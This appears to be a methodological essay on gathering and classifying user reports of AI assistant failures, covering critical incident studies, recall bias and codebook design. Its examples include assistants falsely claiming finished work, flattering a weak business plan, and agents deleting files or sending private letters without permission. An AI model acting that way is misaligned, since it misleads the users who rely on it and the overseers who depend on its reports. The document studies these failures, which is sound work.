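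A Virginia Tech thesis, *Investigating the Effectiveness of Applying the Critical Incident Technique*, compared laboratory users with remote users. It tested a version of Castillo's method called RECITE ("remote critical incident technique") on a web interface and a voice interface. The participants' 365 reports contained 117 different problems and 50 descriptions of successes. The two groups differed on only one measure, with laboratory users reporting more successes with the voice interface. The study found no sign that users need an experimenter nearby to notice problems.

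The thesis also compared trained users with usability experts who watched other people work. The experts rated the effect of incidents on the task differently from the users. The experts' results did not correlate with one another either, so the thesis had to analyse each expert separately. This makes expert findings an uncertain standard for judging users. With the voice interface, users reported more problems than expected in planning (working out what to do next), which an observer can easily miss. *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification* likewise found that users were poor at diagnosing their own incidents but supplied information that an expert observer would not have captured.

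In the RECITE study, reports of problems became less frequent over time, while reports of successes did not. Users may have learned to avoid the problems or grown tired of reporting them. Learning seems more likely, since tiredness should have reduced both kinds of report. With an AI assistant, the same decline could mean that users were working around a fault that still existed.

Users also reveal problems through what they do. *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications* (Akers, Jeffries and colleagues, 2012) used undo and erase commands to find usability problems in SketchUp, Google's 3D drawing program. Thirty-five people spent 15 minutes drawing a bridge or a room from a picture and clicked a button whenever they had a problem. Software cut a clip of about 20 seconds around every button click, undo and erase, and each participant explained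 the clips to a partner. The researchers identified 95 problems this way, 25 of them severe.

An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (2009), emphasises that undo and erase revealed over 90 per cent of the severe problems, several of which users' reports alone would have missed. The full counts are much closer than this suggests, with undo and erase revealing 23 of the 25 severe problems and users' reports revealing 22. Three of the problems were revealed only by the commands and two only by the reports. In a second experiment, with 24 people editing photographs in Adobe Photoshop, undo commands and reports revealed the same number of severe problems. Any severe problem that neither method revealed would be absent from all these counts.

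The undo and erase commands produced more false alarms than users' reports did. In SketchUp, 27 per cent of the undo and erase clips showed no problem, compared with 1 per cent of the clips from users' reports. All the commands' false alarms came from erasing, which people also do as a normal part of drawing.

Akers and colleagues asked participants why they hadn't reported the problems that led them to use undo and erase commands, and received 52 explanations. In 30 cases (58 per cent), participants blamed themselves rather than the software. In 16 they thought the problem too minor, and in 6 they forgot. After an early pilot, the researchers had already tried to prevent self-blame by stressing that they were testing the software and by replacing the term "critical incident" with the milder "interface issue". Users of assistants may blame themselves even more readily, because they know that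 the answer depends on how they word the request. A reporting form can discourage self-blame but probably can't eliminate it.

For an assistant, the equivalents of undo might be asking the same question again, requesting a new answer or restoring a file that an agent has changed. These signals could help find failures that users noticed but did not think worth reporting. Akers and colleagues did not test these signals. They found that even in drawing software, undo commands are a poor guide to some problems, especially when a user never discovers a feature and so has nothing to undo.

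The least favourable comparison is a Danish study, *Discount User Based Usability Testing* (Bruun, Gull and Hofmeister, 2007), in which 40 students, split evenly among four methods, did nine tasks in the Thunderbird email program. One group worked in a laboratory, thinking aloud beside a test monitor. The other three groups worked at home and reported problems, one on a critical incident form, one in an online forum and one in a five-day diary. Three evaluators analysed the material from all four groups and found 62 problems in total.

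| Method | All problems (of 62) | Critical (of 21) | Serious (of 17) | Cosmetic (of 24) | Researchers' time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 46 | 20 | 14 | 12 | 55 h |
| Critical incident form | 13 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 h |
| Forum | 15 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5.6 h |
| Diary | 29 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 14.6 h |

The published paper, *Let Your Users Do the Testing* (2009), summarises the result as finding about half of the problems in much less time. In the thesis data, that holds for the critical problems, but across all problems the incident form revealed 13 and the laboratory 46. The three remote methods together revealed 16 of the 21 critical problems in about 25 hours, and the other five appeared only in the laboratory.

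Bruun and colleagues measured something different from Castillo and Hartson, which explains part of the gap between one half and 90 per cent. Castillo and Hartson checked each student's reports against a tape of the same student. Bruun and colleagues compared ten people's reports with evaluators' observations of ten other people, so a remote group could also miss a problem because none of its members ran into it. The remote users had only written instructions and no in-person practice. The laboratory also had an advantage in finding critical problems, because the evaluators classed every problem as critical if the monitor had to help the student past it.

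A study of assistants would probably be more like the Danish one, with people reporting from home after reading a page of instructions. The incident form was the cheapest method and found critical problems more readily than minor ones, which is useful if researchers care most about serious failures. But it missed half of the critical problems, even though every task came with a hint that let the students check whether they had succeeded.

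### Failures that look like success

The students who searched for films could see that a list was missing, and the people drawing in SketchUp had a picture to compare their work with. Few users of an assistant have such a hint, since they often ask because they don't know the answer.

A fluent wrong answer gives the user no sign that it is wrong. If the landlord in the tenancy case had not objected to the wrong notice period, the tenant would have remembered the assistant as helpful.

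Flattery is even harder to notice, because the user enjoys it. Suppose someone shows an assistant a weak business plan and the assistant calls it excellent. If researchers ask her about the conversation that evening, she may well describe it as a success. If the business fails a year later, she will probably blame the market or herself.

Agents act through tools such as a mailbox or a file system, so they can fail where the user isn't looking. The user sees the final summary, but the agent may have opened a private folder, skipped four of eleven emails or changed a setting. In the coding-agent reports discussed earlier, even experienced developers often noticed a failure only after it had caused damage.

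The raters in the SketchUp study gave their highest impact score to problems that stopped the work, lost data or produced a wrong result that the user did not notice. Reports and undo commands are poor ways to find these unnoticed errors, because both depend on the user suspecting a problem. Assistants create many more opportunities for such errors than conventional software does, since much of their output is statements the user can't check at a glance.

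### What a silent transcript means

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to count failures that users did not react to. They drew 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 1, 2024. WildChat users received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names. Potts and Sudhof excluded immediate refusals and conversations labelled adversarial or explicit in the collection.

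AI models judged the conversations in two stages. First, three models tagged each turn with any of 63 signals, such as a factual error by the assistant or a repeated request by the user. Then Claude Opus 4.6 read a short report of the tags, but not the conversation, and decided whether a failure had occurred and whether the user had visibly reacted to it.

It found failures in 62,557 conversations. Of these, 12 per cent were visible, 79 per cent were invisible and 9 per cent were mixed, meaning that the user reacted to some failures and not to others. Potts and Sudhof sort the invisible and mixed failures into eight patterns, and one conversation can show several:

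- *The confidence trap:* the assistant presents something false with unjustified certainty, and the user accepts it.
- *The silent mismatch:* the assistant plausibly answers a different question, and neither side points this out.
- *The drift:* the conversation moves away from what the user wanted.
- *The death spiral:* the user keeps asking or correcting, and the assistant keeps giving much the same answer.
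- *The contradiction unravel:* the assistant contradicts an earlier statement without admitting it.
- *The walkaway:* the user stops writing although the problem remains unsolved.
- *The partial recovery:* somebody corrects a mistake, but the user still doesn't get everything she needed.
- *The mystery failure:* something went wrong and none of the other patterns explains it.

The walkaway was the most common, followed by the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. Only ten conversations were mystery failures.

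The 79 per cent figure counts users who showed no reaction in the conversation, so it doesn't mean that users fail to notice 79 per cent of an assistant's failures. Many of them may have known that something was wrong, and people often leave a conversation because the answer was useless. The caterer's conversation would also count as invisible because she wrote nothing more, but by Friday she could have filed an excellent report.

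Conversation length also matters. In 63 per cent of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so there was no later message in which to complain. Among the longer conversations, 50 per cent of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof treat this as evidence that short conversations do not account for the finding, but short conversations do seem to account for a good part of it, and 50 per cent is the more informative figure.

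The agreement between models may also overstate how reliable their judgements are. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed in 94 per cent of their failure judgements when they worked from the reports of tags, compared with 86 per cent when they read the conversations. But a short report leaves less to disagree about, and both models read the same one. Agreement on the tags themselves was weaker, at 0.49 for factual errors on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some tags also describe fairly mild faults, such as giving more than the user asked for, which may help explain why the models found failures in 63 per cent of all conversations.

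The conversations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single messages to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent, which is good evidence that newer models fail less often on these requests. Nearly all the remaining failures were invisible, but the design almost guaranteed this because no user ever saw the new answers.

Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where programmers can run the code, see that it fails and complain. Silent mismatches were unusually common in creative writing. A taxonomy built only from reports would therefore probably have detailed categories for faulty code and few for subjects in which users can't test the answer. The student trial described earlier shares this limitation because it relied on students to notice failures.

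### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent system

Conversations record at least some of what the user saw, whereas *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures behind the scenes in a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing a daily digest, and sends the results to Wu's messaging apps. Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic check passed.

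Wu sorts them by the way the error escaped notice:

- In eight, somebody had left out a step in setting up the system, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked and its empty result looked normal.
- In five, one part of the system swallowed an error message or passed it on without its cause.
- In four, the program relied on an assumption that turned out to be false in actual use.
- In four, a language model turned an error into a believable story.
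- In one, the program was correct but the operating environment behaved in an unexpected way.

The fabricated stories are the hardest for a reader to detect. In one incident, a damaged character in a stored note caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in the material for a daily analysis. The model that wrote the analysis treated them as news. It produced a confident report of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible".

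Some of the other failures were obvious to users, but the software did not detect them. For 13 hours, every message to the assistant received an empty reply. The agent had inadvertently caused this by writing a note into a file that controlled how the system answered. Each component then worked as designed, so no alarm went off, but anyone waiting for an answer could tell something was wrong. The longest failure was a backup that the operating system blocked for 60 days.

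A person reading the output eventually discovered about 70 per cent of the silent failures. Typical clues were a digest that looked shallow or an analysis that never arrived. The system's 4,286 unit tests caught almost none, partly because a failure caught by a test would not have entered the collection. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found none that the existing automatic audit could have fully caught in advance. After Wu added new checks, the audit could block 13 of the 15 from recurring.

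This is direct evidence from an AI assistant that a person can find failures that a large set of tests misses. However, it comes from one system whose only user was its developer, who knew what each job should produce and set aside half an hour a week to look for problems. A subscriber who received the report on Hugging Face might have believed it. Wu and an AI collaborator classified the incidents, with no independent coder. The collection leaves out every failure that was still undetected when the study ended, so the longest delays may exceed 60 days.

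Wu argues that incident reports should record how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it. The discovery field in the form above covers both. Those answers could show which failures users tend to discover late. Researchers should look for those failures without waiting for reports.

### Looking where users can't

Log signals, such as repeated requests or restored files, are the easiest way to supplement user reports. They work best for failures that the user noticed but didn't report. For agents, software can also compare what the assistant claimed to have done with the record of its actions, which would have exposed the caterer's missing emails on Tuesday. These checks can also fail without anyone noticing. Wu discovered 67 checks that had been passing for months because they were running empty commands, and now tests each new check by causing the fault it should detect.

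Expert review suits answers that the user can't judge, such as medical or legal advice. One expert is not enough, because when the three evaluators in the Danish study watched the same laboratory recordings, any two agreed on only about half of the problems that either had found. Reviewers also need the facts of the case, because the same answer about a tenancy agreement can be right for one tenant and wrong for another.

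In a random audit, reviewers examine conversations chosen by chance, so unlike the previous two methods, it doesn't need a complaint or other signal to direct them to a conversation. This makes it the best way to estimate how many failures users and log signals both miss. Researchers can improve the odds of catching rare failures by sampling more heavily from subjects in which a mistake would be dangerous and hard to see.

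The table below matches these supplements to different kinds of failure. It is an extrapolation from the studies above, none of which tested the whole combination.

| When the user can see it | Kind of failure | What may alert the user | Supplement to user reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | The assistant refuses, doesn't reply or repeats the same useless answer | The conversation itself | Log signals: repeated requests, corrections and abandoned conversations |
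| At once, but the user blames herself | The assistant misreads an ordinary request | An answer that doesn't fit | Log signals: reworded requests and requests for a new answer |
| Later | The assistant claims to have finished an action that it left incomplete | A missing result or a complaint from someone else | Log signals: a comparison of the claim with the record of actions |
| Later | A scheduled task stops running | An expected message doesn't arrive | Log signals: an alert when the output is missing |
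| Later, if events expose it | The assistant gives wrong advice on which the user acts | A bill, a refusal or a second opinion | Expert review of answers on high-risk subjects |
| Usually never | The assistant invents a plausible fact that nobody checks | Usually nothing | Random audit, with experts checking the facts |
| Usually never | The assistant flatters the user or confirms a poor plan | Usually nothing, and the user may be pleased | Random audit, with expert review of the plan before the assistant's answer |
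| Never, unless it causes damage | An agent reads, changes or sends something outside the user's view | Nothing in the final summary | Random audit of complete action records against the user's permissions |

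## How memory and delay distort reports

Users who notice a failure may not describe it to anyone for weeks. By then they have forgotten some failures and misremembered others. Both are forms of recall bias, the systematic error caused by selective or inaccurate memory.

Survey researchers and psychologists have measured recall bias since the 1960s, mostly in reports of hospital stays, household repairs and other subjects unrelated to AI. Their studies are a good guide to the direction of each error, but the percentages probably won't apply to reports about AI assistants.

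### How accounts change with time

Forgetting is the simplest error. Charles Cannell and colleagues (1965) interviewed people about their hospital stays in the past year, which the researchers already knew about from records. People left out 3 per cent of the stays that had ended within the previous ten weeks and 42 per cent of those about a year old. They left out 26 per cent of one-day stays, but only 10 per cent of stays of five days or more. A taxonomy built from late reports will therefore include too few minor failures and old ones.

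People also remember emotional events better. Willem Wagenaar, a Dutch psychologist, recorded about 2,400 events from his own life over six years and then tested his memory of them (1986). He recalled an event better if he had rated it at the time as unusual or emotionally involving. He was the only subject, but if other people are similar, late reports will include many upsetting failures, such as rude replies, and few mundane ones, such as wrong tax rates.

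In telescoping, people remember an event as more recent than it was. John Neter and Joseph Waksberg (1964) asked American homeowners about the past month's repairs. In some interviews, they first reminded homeowners of the jobs reported in the previous interview. Without the reminder, people reported about 40 per cent more jobs and 55 per cent more spending, which suggests that big jobs shifted forward in time more easily than small ones. If users misdate serious AI failures the way homeowners misdated big repairs, they will report some of last spring's failures as last month's. The developer might then look for the fault in a newer model that doesn't have it.

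People also tend to judge an episode by its worst moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993) had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by one degree. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. By analogy, a user may remember an hour of wrong answers as a success if the last answer was right. Late reports would then include many sudden failures, such as a deleted file, but few conversations that slowly drifted off course.

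Finally, people misremember what they thought beforehand once they know the outcome. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) asked Israeli students how likely various results were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Of the students questioned three to six months afterwards, 84 per cent remembered their estimates as closer to what they believed had happened than they really were. Similarly, the tenant who now owes £900 may write that the assistant's answer looked suspicious from the start. An analyst who believes this will record that the user ignored a visible error, even though the answer was convincing and nobody could have spotted the error without opening the agreement.

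### What researchers have tested on incident reports

Miranda Capra ran the most direct test of how delay affects critical incident reports. In her 2001 thesis, *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification*, users watched a recording of their own session and reported incidents from it. Capra also compared this technique with reporting incidents as they happened and, according to *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems*, found the two about equally effective.

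That result is weak evidence about unaided memory, because the participants had the whole session in front of them. The SketchUp experiment has the same limitation, since its participants described each problem from a video clip soon afterwards. The researchers discarded only 4 of 353 clips because the person couldn't remember enough to answer any questions, and another 25 because the video and commentary together were unclear. So forgetting is a small problem when people have a recording and the delay is less than an hour.

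A short delay may even produce fuller accounts. Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, combined 29 studies that compared thinking aloud during a task with thinking aloud afterwards. Users who talked afterwards gave more explanations, described more problems and suggested more design changes. The extra explanations can help in building a taxonomy, but some may be wrong, since people who already know how a task ended may make up reasons that fit the outcome.

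There is less evidence on longer delays, and it mostly concerns opinions. In *Validity of Three Discount Methods for Measuring Perceived Usability*, students used a library website, a can opener and a digital timer, and some did not rate them until two weeks later, by email. Their average ratings did not differ detectably from those that other students gave immediately. The comparison is weakened because the researchers had to suspend random assignment for two weeks to finish before the exams. Ratings also don't show how well users remember specific incidents, since a user can remember that a can opener was awkward without remembering which step went wrong.

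The same article describes a more relevant experiment, by Russell and Oren (2009). They showed people screenshots of a personalised home page, asked what they had done with it over the past month and checked the answers against activity logs. Recall was very accurate, even for details that the screenshots didn't show. This is the best evidence that a good reminder can help people remember events from a month ago, though using a home page is simpler than having a long conversation about a tenancy agreement.

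When people recall problems with technology without a reminder, they seem to remember the ones that interrupted them. *User recalled occurrences of usability errors* (2003) collected remembered frustrations with various technologies. Many came from the stage where users see the result of an action, and most of those had broken the user's concentration. The study had no log of everything that went wrong, so it could not show whether such problems were more common or just easier to remember. In *Critical incident techniques*, Edvardsson and Roos (2001) argue that researchers can't understand what makes an incident critical to a customer without considering memory and judgement. On that view, an incident can become or stop being critical long after it happened.

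People also leave out things they remember well. *Narrative text biases attending the critical incidents technique* (Burns, Williams and Maxham, 2000) reports an experiment with written accounts in which women disclosed more than men, people disclosed more to friends than to strangers, and writers disclosed more about topics that mattered to them. People who fill in a web form are writing to strangers, so they probably disclose less. If analysts judge severity by the amount of detail, they will underrate failures that happened to people who write little. Asking everyone the same short questions reduces this problem.

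### Whether forgetting is useful

Forgetting might help researchers who are interested only in serious failures. After a month, few users will remember a bad paragraph, but the caterer will remember her two lost orders for years. Asking for incidents monthly would therefore filter out minor failures without extra work. The hospital study supports this, because people forgot short stays more often than long ones.

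But in the same study, people left out 21 per cent of hospital stays for the most embarrassing or threatening diagnoses, compared with 10 per cent for the least. Some serious assistant failures involve similar subjects, such as a bad answer about an infection or a debt, so users may leave them out of their reports too.

A strong memory can still be inaccurate. On 12 September 2001, Jennifer Talarico and David Rubin asked 54 American students how they had heard about the previous day's terrorist attacks, and about an ordinary event from the same week. They asked again one, six or 32 weeks later. The two kinds of memory lost consistency at the same rate, but the students remained much more confident in their memories of the attacks. By analogy, the user who lost a year of files may describe the incident vividly and confidently but get the order of events wrong.

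The order of events often determines a failure's category. If the user typed "clean up the folder" before the agent deleted the files, the agent misunderstood an instruction, but if the user typed it afterward, the agent acted without permission. People who report an incident late may misremember that order. Their reports can still establish that agents delete files people wanted to keep, which the developer may not know, but they are poor evidence of why it happened. Analysts should therefore take the cause from the transcript or leave it blank.

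### How well people remember their chatbot use

Several recent studies have compared people's accounts of their chatbot use with logs of that use. They deal with habits rather than failures, so they test memory for incidents only indirectly.

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 regular users of ChatGPT or Claude to rank the ways they used it for personal questions. The participants then ran their chat histories, 140,834 messages, through a tool that used an AI model to label each message. Only 12 of the 52 had correctly named their most frequent use. Participants tended to overestimate how often they asked for help working something out, and to underestimate how often they asked the assistant what to think or do. When a use that involved asking what to think or do was among a person's three most common, the person had ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49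 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for uses that involved help working something out. The results were much the same when the researchers looked only at the past six months, the period they had asked about.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. Cheng and colleagues note that participants may have understood the categories differently from how the model applied them. Two human annotators agreed with only 30 and 47 per cent of the model's labels for one category, asking the assistant to interpret a person or situation. The broader division into the two kinds of use was more reliable, with both annotators agreeing with 78 per cent of the labels. The direction of the gap also matches *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which found in three experiments with 2,691 participants that people used AI for simple tasks more often than they believed.

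If users forget how often they let an assistant decide for them, they may also fail to connect a bad decision with the assistant's advice. A collection of remembered incidents would then underrepresent failures caused by bad advice. None of these studies tested that inference.

People can also remember things that never happened, even soon after an interaction. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot tried to persuade people about public policy. At the end of the survey, 150 of the 509 people in the control group said they had seen a label before the chat identifying it as AI, although the researchers had shown them none. Some may have been guessing, but users could similarly misremember whether an assistant displayed a warning or asked for confirmation, details which can change a report's category.

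### What a transcript can and can't correct

Suppose the caterer had waited two months and then written, "I told it to email all eleven and to let me know if any of them failed." Her transcript shows that she never asked the assistant to report failures. She had assumed it would, and after losing two orders she remembers the assumption as an instruction. An analyst who read only her account would record an ignored instruction, but the transcript shows that the assistant falsely claimed to have finished the work.

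A transcript shows what each side wrote, in what order and on what date, and often which model was used. It can therefore correct telescoping (misremembering how long ago something happened) and many of the errors users make about the order of events. Transcripts don't help if the user has deleted the conversation, and an analyst with sixty conversations to choose from still has to work out which one the report describes.

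A transcript also leaves out what the user was thinking. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with AI models and collected 10,174 private notes on why they sent each message and what they thought of each answer. In one conversation, an inexperienced traveller asked for help preparing for a conference abroad and received a standard checklist. She privately noted that it was generic and ignored the conference, but her next message only asked for a more structured version. The strongest models had difficulty inferring such thoughts from the conversation. An analyst reading a transcript has the same problem, so users' own statements of what they believed are still necessary, even though hindsight may have altered them.

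The third gap is what happened after the conversation, and here delay improves a report. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension that asked users to rate a conversation straight away and again after a related event, such as an email confirming a booking. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 182 conversations and reassessed 71 of them. When they changed their rating for trust, they mostly lowered it. They attributed this to having checked the answer or looked at the options again, not just to the passage of time. The result is only suggestive with eight people, but it fits the caterer, who would have rated her conversation highly on Tuesday. A researcher who treated every later revision as memory error would discard the most useful part of the caterer's report.

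### Reducing the errors, cheapest methods first

The simplest measure is to ask users to report a failure within a day of discovering it. Counting from the failure itself would exclude every failure that users discover more than a day later. Busy users can press a button to mark the conversation and describe the failure that evening. Castillo and Hartson's students put off most of their reports even when told to send them at once, so asking users to mark the conversation is more realistic than asking them to complete a form immediately.

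Researchers who ask about a past period should keep it short and give it a clear beginning. A panel makes this easy, because each monthly form can list what the person has already reported, and researchers can ask only for what has happened since. They can catch most of the remaining errors by checking the dates in the transcripts. Wagenaar found that a reminder of what had happened worked best for bringing back a memory, and that a date was almost useless. So asking "What did you use the assistant for when you were planning the move?" will probably recover more than asking "What went wrong in the second week of May?"

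Opening the transcript before writing takes the user a few more minutes. Russell and Oren's experiment is the main reason to expect it to help. But reading the transcript first could also lead the user to summarise the conversation and forget to mention what she thought and did. A sensible order is to write two sentences from memory, then read the transcript, then write the full account. Researchers should keep both versions, because the differences between them are data on recall.

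For the most serious incidents, an interview is worth the cost. Police forces use the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed in the 1980s to help witnesses remember more. The interviewer asks the witness to picture the surroundings and their state of mind, to report every detail however trivial, to tell the story in a different order and to describe it from another person's position. Compared with a standard interview, it produces more correct details. The proportion that are correct stays about the same, so it also produces more wrong ones. An interview about an assistant might begin like this:

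> Where were you when you found out? What were you trying to finish? Take me backwards from there to the moment you opened the conversation. Tell me everything you did, even if it seems unimportant.

A cognitive interview can take an hour and needs a trained interviewer. It is better to leave out the step that asks users to recall the incident from another position, since asking what the assistant "saw" invites speculation.

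Diaries take the most effort, because participants have to keep them up even on days when nothing goes wrong. *More than Decision Support* (2026) is a good model. For four weeks, patients recorded why they had consulted a chatbot about their health, attached a link to or screenshot of their questions, and gave their opinion of the exchange. They also logged visits to clinicians, including prescriptions and other outcomes. Of the 587 entries, 478 concerned chatbots alone, 29 clinicians alone, and 80 both. Those 80 are the most valuable for a failure taxonomy because they record both the chatbot's advice and what a professional then said. The researchers did not correct bad advice during the study. A diary designed to find dangerous failures would need a rule for when researchers should step in.

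### A test of recall

Researchers can measure how much a panel forgets by comparing its reports with its chat histories. In a hypothetical study, 500 people agree to share their histories, and each has about 60 conversations a month. On the first of the month, before looking at their histories, they report every incident they remember from the previous month. The researchers then draw 3,000 of the 30,000 conversations at random. Reviewers who haven't seen the reports mark each failure as minor, moderate or serious, and a colleague checks whether the user had reported it. This estimates the reporting fraction, the share of real failures of a given kind that users report.

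| Severity | Failures found by reviewers | Also reported by the user | Reporting fraction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 240 | 12 | 5% | 3–9% |
| Moderate | 60 | 15 | 25% | 16–37% |
| Serious | 5 | 3 | 60% | 23–88% |

In this example the fraction rises with severity, as expected if people are more likely to remember serious events. But the bottom row is based on only five failures, and its interval overlaps the one above it. Sampling more heavily from risky subjects would narrow that interval. The reviewers also miss any failure that isn't visible in the text, such as a wrong notice period in an agreement they haven't seen.

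People may report a low fraction of failures because they forgot them, never noticed them, or preferred not to mention them. To separate these explanations, the researchers could assign another 500 people at random to report every evening. If that group reported 40 per cent of its moderate failures, delay would account for roughly 15 percentage points of what the monthly group missed. The 60 per cent that the daily group left out would be failures that people overlooked or kept to themselves. Daily questions probably make people more watchful, so forgetting may account for less than 15 points.

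The researchers can use the same data to test how accurately people remember incidents. For every report with a matching transcript, they compare the date, the order of events and any words the user attributes to the assistant. They can measure telescoping directly by counting the reports that match a conversation from an earlier month. If users remember serious incidents well but get the order of events wrong, the analysts can use the reports to find the conversations and the transcripts to classify them.

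The panel's willingness to share is a possible source of bias. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 425 established ChatGPT users who agreed to a further donation of data had averaged almost the same number of conversations a day as 342 who did not (medians of 0.252 and 0.259). Similar usage doesn't show that the two groups had the same kinds of conversation. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that donors differed from other participants and adjusted its results with a statistical model of who donates. Such a model can correct only for characteristics the researchers have measured, and they are unlikely to have measured whether a participant had recently experienced a humiliating failure.

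## Sorting reports into categories and testing the result

After collecting the reports and transcripts, researchers have to sort several hundred stories into categories that other people could apply in the same way. Woolsey found this the hardest and most frustrating part of a critical incident study. Flanagan thought it took "insight, experience, and judgment" and was unavoidably subjective. Researchers can still write down their rules and test whether someone else who follows them sorts the reports the same way.

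### Splitting accounts into incidents

One account often contains several incidents. Suppose the caterer had added this to her report:

> I told it that four emails were missing and asked it to send those. It sent all eleven again, and two customers thought I had changed the date a second time.

The false claim on Tuesday and the duplicate emails on Friday are separate failures, and the developer would fix them in different places. A workable rule is to record a new incident whenever the assistant does something new that has its own consequence.

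Reports often describe more than one kind of failure. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described a failure. About 35 per cent of those described more than one kind. A single thread can also contain several people's reports. Yan found three people's separate episodes in one bug report thread.

Two people should do the splitting independently on at least part of the material, because they may not agree on what counts as an incident. In *Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006), 44 usability practitioners and graduate students watched the same ten-minute recording of a person using a website. On average, each found 22 per cent of the problems and 34 per cent of the severe ones. The reliability of their problem detection was 37 per cent overall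 and 50 per cent for severe problems. Agreement should be higher for written reports than for a video, because the user has already picked out the problem, but nobody has measured this for reports about assistants.

### Eight incidents in three frames

Before sorting, researchers choose a frame of reference, which is the aspect of the incidents they will sort by. Flanagan advised choosing it according to how the results will be used. For AI assistant failures, the obvious candidates are the assistant's behaviour, the cause of the failure and the harm. The table below classifies eight invented incidents in all three ways.

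| Incident | Behaviour | Cause, if the transcript shows it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails: the assistant told a caterer it had emailed eleven customers, but only seven emails went out. | False claim of finished work | Mishandled a tool's result | Money |
| Labels: it told a parent it had checked twelve allergy labels for a school cake sale, but it had opened only five. Someone spotted nuts in a "nut-free" cake. | False claim of finished work | Mishandled a tool's result | Health (near miss) |
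| Notice: it gave a tenant the wrong notice period and cited the wrong clause. | False statement | Unknown | Money |
| Dose: it gave a father the adult dose of a medicine, although he had said earlier that the patient was six. A pharmacist stopped him. | False statement | Lost earlier information | Health (near miss) |
| CV: while shortening a CV, it added a diploma the applicant didn't have. The employer found out. | False statement | Unknown | Lost job |
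| Photos: a user asked which photos to delete and told it to change nothing. Later in the conversation it deleted 300. | Action without permission | Lost earlier information | Lost data |
| Letter: it sent a letter about a woman's illness to every tenant in her building instead of her landlord. | Action without permission | Mishandled a tool's result | Privacy |
| Chest pain: it suggested breathing exercises to a man who had mentioned his heart condition forty messages earlier. His wife called an ambulance. | Missing warning | Lost earlier information | Health (near miss) |

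Sorting by behaviour groups the reports about the emails and the labels, so the developer can see that the fault that lost a caterer two orders could also have put a child in hospital. Sorting by harm would instead group the labels with the dose and the chest pain. That would suit a health regulator, but it would hide the fault that the emails and labels share.

Sorting by cause groups the incidents involving the dose, the photos and the chest pain, because in all three the assistant lost track of something the user had said earlier. Neither of the other frames shows this link between incidents that look unrelated. This is probably the most useful grouping for an engineer. However, the transcripts show no cause for two of the eight incidents, and the causes assigned to the other six depend on the analyst's reading of the logs.

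Users can't supply the missing causes. *An Exploration of End-User Critical Incident Classification* found that they diagnose their own incidents poorly because correct classification requires a lot of detail. That was with conventional software, and an assistant's workings are even less visible to users.

The safest plan is to sort by behaviour, which is usually clear from the user's account or the transcript, and to record cause and harm in separate fields. Yan's study shows why separate fields help. After coding 15 episodes by the kind of gap between what users expected and what the software enforced, Yan found that these codes did not show where in the agent each failure had happened. Yan added a second field for this, with six stages such as permissions, the command that actually ran and recovery, and also coded the first 15 episodes by stage. The two fields together showed that all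 five failures at the recovery stage involved controls whose coverage users couldn't see. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest where a developer might look.

### Writing definitions and coding the rest

Butterfield, Borgen and colleagues (2009) describe the sorting in unusual detail in *Using the Enhanced Critical Incident Technique in Counselling Psychology Research*. They take three randomly chosen interviews at a time, put each incident into an existing category if it fits, and create a new category if it doesn't. At first there are nearly as many categories as incidents. As they add incidents, they merge categories that overlap and split those that have become too broad. In their study of workers coping with change, for example, they split "Support" into three categories for support from friends and family, from colleagues and from professionals.

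Reports about assistants are much shorter than interviews, so a first batch of about fifty is reasonable. It should cover different assistants, months and kinds of user. Two people sort the batch separately before comparing their piles, because it is hard to think of different categories after seeing someone else's.

They then write a definition for each category. An entry might look like this:

The category *false claim of finished work* covers reports in which the assistant states or clearly implies that it has completed an action when it has not. It includes partly finished work that the assistant describes as finished, and checks it says it made but did not make. It excludes unfinished work that the assistant said was unfinished, and finished work that contains mistakes. In a borderline case, the assistant writes "I'll email them now" and sends nothing. This belongs in the category if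 the user had no reason to expect another message.

Without the rules for inclusion, one coder could file the allergy labels under "false statement", since "I have checked all twelve" is false. A good definition also names things a coder can observe. Potts and Sudhof told their AI coder to recognise visible failures by signs such as corrections, expressions of frustration and repeated requests. Their definition of invisible failures is weaker, because it adds that this is "the most dangerous category". A codebook should leave out such remarks, because they could encourage a coder to use the category too often.

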